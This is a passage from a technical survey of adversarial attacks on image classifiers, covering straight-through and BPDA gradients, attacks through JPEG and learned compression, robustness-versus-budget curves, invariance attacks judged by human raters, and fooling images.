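The straight-through method comes from research on training neural networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied networks whose neurons make hard yes-or-no decisions. One of the four methods they compared, which they credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, applies the hard threshold in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. The gradient is biased. It has the right sign with one layer of such neurons, but not necessarily with several. The method still gave the lowest test error in their experiment on handwritten digits, 1.39%, compared with 1.60% for the best conventional network.

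Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this into a general attack called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker chooses a differentiable stand-in $h$ for the defence's transform $g$. One step of the attack goes like this:

1. Run the current image $x$ through the real transform, and compute the classifier's loss on $g(x)$.
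2. Backpropagate through the classifier to get the slopes of the loss at $g(x)$.
3. Carry those slopes back to $x$ through $h$ instead of $g$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step from $x$, return to the budget and repeat.

When $h$ is the identity, step 3 does nothing, and the gradient is simply the classifier's own gradient at the transformed image:

$$\nabla_x J(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z J(z, y)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

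The stand-in replaces the transform only on the backward pass. The forward pass has to use the real transform so that the attacker sees what the classifier will receive. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

### When the identity misleads

The identity is a natural stand-in for $g$ when $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, which is what a defender wants from a transform. For the attack to work, a small change to $x$ must also produce a similar change in $g(x)$, and with JPEG this often fails for fine patterns.

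Suppose that adding the finest checkerboard to the compressed image would raise the loss. An attacker following the straight-through gradient adds the checkerboard to the uncompressed image. On a plain grey block at quality 40, JPEG erases this pattern at any strength that a budget of 8/255 allows. The compressed image and the next gradient therefore stay the same, and the attacker keeps adding a pattern that never reaches the classifier.

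Applying the straight-through gradient only to the rounding step doesn't solve this. If $C$ is the cosine transform and $Q$ the multiplication by the quantisation table, JPEG turns a block $x$ into

$$g(x) = C^{-1} Q \,\mathrm{round}\big(Q^{-1} C x\big).$$

If the attacker treats JPEG's rounding step as the identity, the remaining product $C^{-1} Q Q^{-1} C$ is also the identity. The gradient is then the same as if the attacker had treated all of JPEG as the identity, apart from the handling of colour and of values outside the permitted range.

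*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) designs perturbations that people can add to their photographs to stop others from training an image generator on their faces. Social media sites compress uploads, and at quality 50 only 56.5% of a perturbation's high-frequency energy survived, compared with at least 95% at low frequencies. The paper uses a straight-through gradient for the rounding and argues that this moves the perturbation into frequencies that survive. By the algebra above, the backward pass does not favor those frequencies, so any benefit must come from computing the loss on compressed images over a range of quality settings. The new perturbations beat an earlier method at all nine settings tested, but the test covered only four images and didn't include training a generator on them.

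### Differentiable JPEG

A better stand-in takes account of where each number lies between two rounding thresholds. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with

$$\mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3.$$

This approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its derivative is $3r^2$, where $r$ is the distance to the nearest whole number. In the one-pixel example, 0.52 is 5.2 rounding steps, so $r$ is 0.2. The derivative is then 0.12, and the gradient of the score is 0.48. Just below the threshold at 0.55, the gradient would be almost 3.

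The gradient is therefore largest for the patterns whose strengths a small change would round to the next whole number. Most of the fine patterns in a photograph have strengths far below their table entries, so they get very little weight. The other steps of JPEG are already differentiable. The attacker uses the smooth version of rounding in both the forward and backward passes, which works because it is close to real rounding. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) takes the same approach to JPEG and to reductions in colour precision. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) lists another option from research on training, which replaces the rounding with random noise as wide as one rounding interval.

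Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the resulting images with an ordinary JPEG encoder. The table shows the network's accuracy under a ten-step attack with a budget of 3/255.

| Attacker's gradient | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Ignores JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
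| Differentiable JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Combined over all four settings | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

If the attacker assumes the right JPEG quality setting, the attack is almost as successful as against an undefended network. But the images overfit to that setting, and at quality 25 they do no better than images made without considering JPEG. Combining the gradients for all four settings, with more weight on those where the loss is still low, largely fixes this, so a defender who keeps the quality setting secret or picks it at random gains only a little.

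The effect is larger when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. At a budget of 7/255 and JPEG quality 25, an attack that ignored JPEG produced the chosen label for 0.1% of images, and the combined attack did so for 69.1%.

### Attacks that need no gradient through JPEG

An attacker can also avoid the problem by querying the model and keeping whatever changes work, as the low-frequency boundary attack does, or by making images on one model and using them against another. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) describes a black-box attack, which doesn't use the target's internal details. It succeeded on 65.4% of attempts against JPEG on CIFAR-10, well ahead of several query-based attacks. That rate is fairly low compared with attacks that use gradients, but the attack needs much less access to the model.

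Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, consider an attacker who alters the image after compression. The compression can't remove the perturbation, and the attacker needs only the classifier's ordinary gradient. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack left a ResNet-18 with 8.5% accuracy on compressed images and 23.4% on uncompressed ones. They conclude that compression makes the classifier easier to attack. The experiment doesn't test JPEG as a defence, which works only if the compression comes after the attack.

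### Transforms that already have a gradient

Blurring needs no stand-in, because it only takes weighted sums. If $G$ is the matrix of weights, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_x J(Gx, y) = G^\top \nabla_z J(z, y)\,\big|_{z=Gx}.$$

Away from the image's borders, backpropagating through the blur is the same as blurring the classifier's gradient, because the Gaussian weights are symmetric. This almost removes one-pixel stripes from the gradient, so the attacker favours smooth patterns that survive the blur. Treating the blur as the identity would lose this information.

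Resizing by interpolation also takes weighted sums, and padding only adds fixed black pixels, so gradients pass through random resizing and padding. Randomized smoothing adds noise, which leaves the gradient intact. Its final vote counts hard labels, which have a derivative of zero, but the attacker can use the base classifier's probabilities instead.

| Defence | Gradient for one run | What the attacker must add |
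|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Zero almost everywhere | A stand-in, or an attack without gradients |
| Gaussian blur | Exact | Nothing |
| Random resizing and padding | Exact for that size and position | An average over many draws |
| Randomized smoothing | Exact for that noise, using probabilities | An average over many draws |

### Averaging over the randomness

The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. An attacker who doesn't know which transform $t$ the defence will draw can try to raise the average loss over all of them. Under mild conditions, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

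$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J(t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x J(t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(t_i(x), y).$$

At each PGD step, the attacker draws $k$ new random transforms, computes a gradient through each and averages the gradients. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the transforms include rounding, the attacker uses a differentiable approximation of the rounding to compute each gradient.

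The number of draws matters because PGD uses only the sign of each slope. Suppose a pixel's slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across draws. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, compared with 74% for an average of 10 draws and 98% for an average of 100. Taking many PGD steps has a similar effect, since errors in different directions partly cancel.

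Fresh draws also prevent the overfitting that Xie and colleagues saw when they tested four padding positions. The overfitting affected iterative attacks, which can exploit details that work only at the positions used to create the image. Images from one-step attacks transferred well to other positions.

Randomness makes attacks require more computation. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) used BPDA and averaged gradients on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. Fewer than 20 steps gave the target label a probability of 0.8 when the defence had no randomness, while reaching 0.6 against randomized defences took 20 to 140 steps, depending on the defence, and required larger perturbations. The attacks still worked, and an attacker with more computing time can run the extra steps.

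Random defences are also harder to evaluate. If the defence averages many predictions, an attacked image that fools it on 40% of draws will often still get the right label. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore argues that an attack should count as successful only if it fools an accurate estimate of the average. Attackers and defenders have typically used 10 to 30 draws. Judging an attack's success from too few draws can make a defence look weaker than it is, while estimating the attacker's gradient from too few can make it look stronger.

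### Reversing the sign

A label-keeping attacker uses the same gradients but steps the other way, to lower the loss for the original label. In the one-pixel example, if the score is that loss, the attacker subtracts 0.05 instead of adding it. The pixel goes from 0.52 to 0.47, which still rounds to 0.5, and then to 0.42, which rounds to 0.4 and lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.6. Borji used straight-through gradients in this way to attack models behind non-differentiable transforms.

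A poor approximation of the transform does less harm when the attacker wants to keep the label. A checkerboard that JPEG erases wastes part of a label-changing attacker's budget, but it helps a label-keeping attacker, as do stripes that the defence blurs away. The classifier also already gives the label the attacker wants, so the gradient is needed only to correct any drift from it as the image degrades.

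Averaging also works when the attacker wants the model to keep predicting the original label. The attacker lowers the average loss for that label over many random sizes and positions, so that the prediction stays the same on most draws.

### Adaptive attacks on the defences of Guo and Xie

Athalye and colleagues tested their methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were presented as withstanding white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The nine defences included the input transformations of Guo and colleagues and the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues.

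Guo's five transforms needed different combinations of the two methods:

- For cropping and rescaling, the attackers averaged gradients over random crops.
- For JPEG compression and for reducing the number of levels per pixel value, they used the identity on the backward pass.
- The last two transforms are both random and non-differentiable, so the attackers combined averaging with the identity. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs.

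The strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of 1% of the image's own. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. The paper gives this budget as a typical change per pixel value of 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. The smaller figure fits much better, since 1% of a typical pixel value of 0.5 is 0.005. A change of 0.005 is just over one level out of 255, and across a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels it gives an L2 distance of about 2.6.

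Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing and padding defense with an attack on 21 fixed patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy at a budget of 10/255. Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a smaller budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong on all ten random draws. This is a strict test, because an image that fools the network on 90% of draws passes it only about a third of the time.

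Borji's figures for CIFAR-10 are similar. Under an ordinary label-changing PGD attack, accuracy was 11% with JPEG compression at quality 40 and 0% with random resizing and padding.

### Realistic compression

The JPEG result also holds for newer networks. Räber and colleagues attacked a modern ResNet-50 behind JPEG with 400 PGD steps, using Shin and Song's smooth rounding. Accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs fell from 71.0% to 1.4% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.3% at 4/255.

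They also tested neural networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. Some are designed only to keep the pixel values close to the original, and the result can look blurry. Others are designed for realism, meaning that the output should look like a real photograph even if the network has to invent details such as the texture of leaves.

The table compares ten-step attacks at 4/255 on three kinds of compression. Hyperprior is a learned program without a realism objective. CRDR has adjustable realism, set high here. In the last row, the stand-in is a separate network, a U-Net that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate the compression.

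| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | Realistic CRDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Ignores the compression | 65.7% | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Gradient through the compression | 8.7% | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| Straight-through | 18.7% | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| Trained U-Net | 5.2% | 1.0% | 47.6% |

No single attack is strongest against every transform. The U-Net attack leaves Hyperprior with 1% accuracy, but Hyperprior would seem an almost perfect defence if it were attacked only through its own gradients. The reverse is true for CRDR, where the straight-through attack barely works, probably because the details CRDR invents make it respond to changes very differently from the identity.

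Realistic CRDR is the hardest of the three to attack, but ten steps exaggerate its strength. The next table gives its accuracy as the attack gets longer, on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% |

At 4/255 the accuracy is levelling off at about 19%, compared with 7.7% for the same program at its low realism setting. At 8/255 it was still falling noticeably between 200 and 400 steps. Räber and colleagues take the gap between the two realism settings as evidence that realism itself makes images harder to attack. That may well be true, but 19% is far below the 62% of the best adversarially trained network on the ImageNet leaderboard, although that network is much larger. Placing CRDR in front of leading adversarially trained networks lowered their accuracy in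 every case.

Diffusion models also produce realistic images, but computing exact gradients through their many steps takes a lot of time and memory. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), a popular attack on these defences therefore treats the cleaning process as the identity when computing gradients and averages over its randomness. The figures for CRDR are a reason to be careful with such results, since attacking a realistic transform with the identity left accuracy 20 points higher than attacking it with the true gradient.

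### A patch attack on a robot

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks a program that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The perturbation is a 32 by 32 pixel patch in the view of the robot's wrist camera. The patch covers only about 2% of the picture, but it has as many pixels as a whole CIFAR-10 image, and they can take any value. Without compression, the patch made the robot fail almost every simulated task it could otherwise complete.

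The attack often still worked against JPEG compression at quality 75 or above. At quality 50, its success rate fell to 2% in Tae and Lee's test. When they repeated the test with an adaptive attacker that included JPEG compression in the attack's optimisation loop, the success rate rose to 28.7%.

So the 2% mostly reflected an attacker who hadn't planned for compression. The 28.7% is harder to interpret. The same patch has to work across many scenes without being recomputed, which is harder than altering a single photograph, and JPEG may remove much of the patch's effect. But Tae and Lee report only one adaptive attack, at one quality setting. A better stand-in for JPEG or a combination of settings might do more damage, as both did for Shin and Song, so 28.7% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

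### Telling resistance from a weak attack

When a defence keeps some accuracy under an adaptive attack, either it resists the perturbations or the attack failed to find them. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does, so experiments can't settle the question in the defender's favour. They can show when an attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list four warning signs:

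- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although white-box attackers have more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack missed.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues studied, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds it exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, a warning sign that the white-box attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues then used a differentiable approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and their attack reduced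 accuracy to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone.

Hyperprior shows the same sign, since an attacker who ignored the compression did far more damage than one who used its gradients. Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random numbers and confirmed that they were useless to the attacker. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 79.2% with random numbers and 78.9% with the real gradients. This test takes little compute and works for any defence with a gradient.

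*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a random defence that passed its checks. An attack that averaged gradients was no stronger than ordinary PGD. The defence's accuracy stayed stable under attacks with 1,000 steps and under 10 random restarts, and the gradient-free Square attack did less damage than the gradient attacks.

Realistic CRDR passes most of these checks at small budgets. Attacking it with its own gradients works much better than ignoring the compression, and its accuracy falls to 1.3% after 400 steps at 16/255. The evidence is less clear at large budgets, where attacks using the U-Net stand-in sometimes beat those using the true gradient. Räber and colleagues also measured how irregular the loss is around an attacked image. It varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at both low and high realism. They reasonably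 conclude that realism doesn't make the gradients worse, but equally poor gradients could still make both settings look more robust than they are.

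## Attacks that change the answer as the budget grows

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. For each image $x$, let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, or zero if the classifier is already wrong on $x$. Robust accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$. The curve cannot rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255.

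*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimates these curves with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. Suppose such an attack finds perturbations of size 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09 for five images. Robust accuracy is then 80% without an attack, 60% at a budget of 0.02 and 20% at 0.05. Each size is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the true curve may lie lower.

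### The flat-grey bound

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every test image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10's test images because the ten classes are equally represented. No network, training method or transform can have a robust accuracy above 10% at this budget. Randomness doesn't help, because the defence's output for the grey square cannot depend on the original image. The same limit applies at an L2 budget of 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7.

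Carlini and colleagues point out that the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with another label is less than 9. With an L2 budget of 9, an attacker can therefore replace at least half of the digits with a real image of a different digit. A classifier that classifies both images correctly must change its answer somewhere between them. They also note that noise with an L-infinity norm of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

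### Using the curve to check an attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing an attack by raising the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a real example of another class. If accuracy stays high at budgets where no classifier could do well, the attack is failing. It is also failing if accuracy rises with the budget, since an attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the smaller perturbation.

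Only one of the three ImageNet curves in the table passes this check. The figures for JPEG under an adaptive attack and for Hyperprior, the learned compression program, come from Räber and colleagues, who used 400 PGD steps. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022) report the middle column in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* and apparently made their attacked images on the undefended network.

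| Budget | JPEG, adaptive attack | JPEG, attack ignores it | Hyperprior, attacked through its own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 86% | 79.2% |
| 2/255 | 1.4% | 56% | 79.1% |
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 68% | 78.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.02% | 56% | 79.2% |
| 16/255 | 0.02% | 63% | 77.8% |

The middle column cannot show JPEG's true robustness, because accuracy is higher at 16/255 (63%) than at 2/255 (56%), and an attacker allowed 16/255 could reuse the images made at 2/255. A one-step attack in the same tests left only 13% at 16/255. Hyperprior's curve is almost flat, also because of the attack. When the attack uses a trained substitute for the gradient, accuracy at 8/255 is 0.02%.

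Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Räber and colleagues argue that if a defence fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small ones is more likely to be real, because hidden gradients would hamper the attack at every budget. This is reasonable up to a point, but a larger budget also gives a weak attack more room for error, so an attack that works at 16/255 may still miss perturbations that exist at 2/255.

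### Adversarially trained models beyond their training budget

The CIFAR-10 network that Amini and colleagues tested lost accuracy steadily beyond its training budget, but on handwritten digits the fall is more like a cliff. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at four L-infinity budgets and attacked each with PGD:

| Training budget | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
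| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

On MNIST, raising the training budget can move the point where accuracy collapses, but this works much less well on photographs. *SORA* (2026) compares fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. With N-FGSM, which adds noise before a single attack step, clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 61.2% over that range. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, apparently run at each model's own training budget, fell from 66.4% to 29.2%. Another method, MultiGrad, had 74.9% clean accuracy at 16/255 but 0% under attack.

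Scionis and colleagues measured curves for 30 adversarially trained models and found that ranking models at a single budget can be misleading. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L-infinity perturbations had 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together had 58.9%. The order reverses at larger L2 budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places when ranked with AutoAttack over a range of L2 budgets. L-infinity rankings are more stable past the standard budget, where only one pair of curves crossed.

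A perturbation can also fall outside the training budget by having a different shape. The tested CIFAR-10 model with the best L-infinity curve kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255. Under an L1 budget of 12, which is enough to turn twelve pixel values from black to white, it kept 7.8%. Its training had covered small changes across the whole image but not large changes to a few pixel values.

### Smoothed models beyond their certified radius

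A smoothed classifier may keep its answer well beyond an image's certified radius $R$. If "cat" gets 99% of the votes on the original image, its share would fall to 12% at a distance of $1.5R$ and 1% at $2R$ with the worst possible base classifier.

Real networks withstand larger perturbations than this. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD, they changed its answer within $1.5R$ for 17% of images and within $2R$ for 53%. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often, so these figures are lower bounds on the attacker's success rate. At a large enough distance, the grey square limits smoothed classifiers too. On CIFAR-10, at most 10% of test images can have both the right label and a certified L2 radius above 27.7.

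### When the correct answer changes too

Scoring a model against the original label is fair only while the altered image still shows the original object.

An invariance attack keeps the perturbation below a maximum size, as a label-changing attack does, but tries to change what people see while the model's answer stays the same. People must still be able to name what the resulting image shows, which a label-keeping attack doesn't require. Tramèr and colleagues insist on the maximum size because the attack is trivial without it. To fool a model on a picture of an 8, the attacker could swap in a picture of any other digit that the model misreads as an 8.

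Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel value below 0.5 to black and every other value to white. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so a perturbation has to be close to 0.5 to change the thresholded image. This makes the classifier very robust to L-infinity perturbations. But an attacker can take a 1 and add the missing strokes of a 4 in grey, at a value of 0.45. People then see a 4, but the classifier turns the grey strokes black and answers "1".

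### How the invariance images are made

The automated attack doesn't use the model at all. For an L-infinity budget it goes like this:

1. Take a test digit and collect training images of other digits, choosing pairs that look alike, such as a 1 with a 4 or a 7.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, and also shear and resize them.
3. Pick the version closest to the test digit.
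4. Move each pixel value of the test digit towards that version, by no more than the budget.

A second version limits the L0 distance, which is the number of pixels that change. It finds the pixels that differ substantially between the two digits, groups them into regions and tries changing different combinations of them. A generative network then picks the most convincing result. This halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

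Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images with each automated attack, and one of them also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, of which half were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered test images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | People changed their answer |
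|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% are probably a little high. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 and 14 images in the text of the 2019 paper on the same study. The 48 fits better, because people kept the original label on 34 images and reached no agreement on 18, which leaves 48. The larger numbers may include every image on which the most common answer changed.

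### What the robust models answered

Tramèr and colleagues then gave several models the images on which people had changed their answer. The table shows how often each model agreed with the people. Binary-ABS turns pixels black or white, like the classifier in the example above. A star marks images outside the budget the model was designed for.

| Model | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
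| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4 by the usual measure, but it agreed with people on only 8% of these images, which are within the same budget.

The certified digit model agreed with people on only 12% of the images made by hand, and it rarely changed its answer on the automated ones either. On all 100 automated images at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. People changed their answer on 37 of the 100, so a model that never changed its answer would also score roughly 63%.

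It is less clear how much of this the defences caused. In the 2019 results, the undefended network also got every L-infinity image wrong, so adversarial training could hardly have made things worse. The 33% for the undefended network in the later paper is about seven of 21 images. The L0 gap rests on more images, but its size also depends on the baseline. The undefended network scored 54% in 2019 and 80% in 2020, while the PGD-trained network scored 56% both times.

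Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often, and even those trained below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The effect also appeared at perturbations larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 has no resistance to label-changing attacks at 0.4, but it still keeps its original answer on invariance images at 0.3 and above more often than an undefended network does.

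### The trade-off

The theoretical argument for a trade-off starts from a mismatch between distance and meaning. Let $O(x)$ be the label that a person would give, with $\bot$ for an image that nobody can label. The smallest perturbation that turns an image of class $y$ into another class is

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

A distance is aligned with people's judgement if every image of the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Neither L2 nor L-infinity distance meets this condition. Jacobsen and colleagues turn a photograph of a tennis ball into one of a strawberry with an L2 perturbation of 23.2, yet a nearly invisible perturbation of the same photograph is larger, at 24.3.

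Suppose we train a classifier to keep its answer within a radius $\epsilon$ of the tennis ball photograph. No single $\epsilon$ both allows the correct answer on the strawberry and protects against the nearly invisible perturbation. If $\epsilon$ is 24, the classifier has to call the strawberry a tennis ball. If $\epsilon$ is 23, it can label the strawberry correctly, but the training objective doesn't stop it from changing its answer on the perturbation.

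Enforcing robustness within a radius larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$ guarantees an error, while a smaller radius only permits errors. A perfect classifier would make neither kind of error, so the trade-off comes from using a fixed radius rather than from a limit on classifiers themselves.

Tramèr and colleagues prove in a toy problem that a model can be too robust and still score well on a test set. The true label is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature $x_2$, always +1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the label in the wider world, but it matches the label on, say, 95% of images in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ keeps its 95% accuracy under any L-infinity perturbation below 1. But a perturbation of just over 0.5 can flip the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true label, so an attacker can make this classifier wrong on every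 image.

MNIST seems to contain features like $x_2$. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and perturbations of 0.4 don't change it much. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits made networks rely less on such features and agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

### How people do at the standard budget

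A budget of 0.4 is clearly too large for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 is mostly small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and on average the three got about 64% right. Assuming that people would also correctly label every image the network got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

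The team called an image valid if two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

There were only three raters, all from one research team, and the images were hard even before the attack. The raters' accuracy was about 25% higher on the unattacked versions. If that means percentage points, they also misclassified roughly 11% of the clean images, and about three of the ten points that people lose are unrelated to the attack. The assumption about the other 7,371 images, however, understates the loss, since people would surely miss a few of them.

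The images also came from attacks on a very robust network. Gaziv and colleagues had earlier found that such attacks fool people more than attacks on ordinary networks do, probably because the attacker has to change something meaningful in the image to fool a robust network. The 90% figure therefore may not hold for 8/255 attacks in general. The evidence is clearer at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Sharif and colleagues in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

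The 727 invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

### Is the distance measure at fault?

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that robustness is still the right aim but that L2 and L-infinity distance are bad ways to define it, and they ask for attacks that produce only valid images. Their argument is correct if "robust" means agreeing with people on every image that people can label. Under that definition there is no trade-off, and the certified digit model was never robust.

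There is some evidence that training against small perturbations helps with the broader aim. Engstrom and colleagues found that in robust networks, it is hard to find two images that look different to people but produce nearly the same scores for every class. Tramèr and colleagues mention this result, which seems to conflict with their own. The two are compatible because invariance attacks need only the top label to stay the same.

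A better distance is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify every new image correctly, without a network, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

An imperfect distance can still be useful, and so can a budget that varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, which suggests that one radius for a whole dataset is a poor choice even within L-infinity. Bartoldson and colleagues propose a more modest change to testing, in which people look at the attacked images and drop the ones that no longer show their class. But those images depend on the network under attack, so someone may have to repeat the check for each new network.

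## Perturbations that keep the model's answer while the image dissolves

Label-keeping attacks grew out of research on fooling images, which a network labels confidently even though they look meaningless to people. A label-keeping attack starts from a photograph that the model already classifies correctly, whereas a fooling image can start from anything, even a black square.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images with an evolutionary algorithm. It stores the best image found so far for each class, picks one of them at random, alters it slightly and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher probability. The algorithm needs the network's outputs but not its gradients.

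The experiments altered images in two ways. Changing each pixel independently produced something like television static. Using a small evolving network to compute each pixel's colour from its position produced regular, repetitive patterns. On handwritten digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations for both kinds of image. On ImageNet, against an early network called AlexNet, median confidence reached 88.1% for the patterns but only 21.6% for static, even with four times as many generations. Confidence in static still reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

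The patterns often contained features typical of the class, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. Evolution only has to produce features that distinguish the class from the other 999, not the rest of the object.

Newer networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random number, keeping the change only if the target class becomes more probable. After 50,000 tries, the median confidence was 98.0% on a ResNet-50, with about 1% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% on a vision transformer, with less than 4% changed.

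One remedy is to add a class for fooling images and retrain. When Nguyen and colleagues did this on ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. The ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same technique into the new class, so it may mostly have learned to spot the patterns' style. Gupta and colleagues retrained their networks too, but their method still reached a median confidence of at least 97% with three times as many tries.

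### From fooling images to a minimum distance

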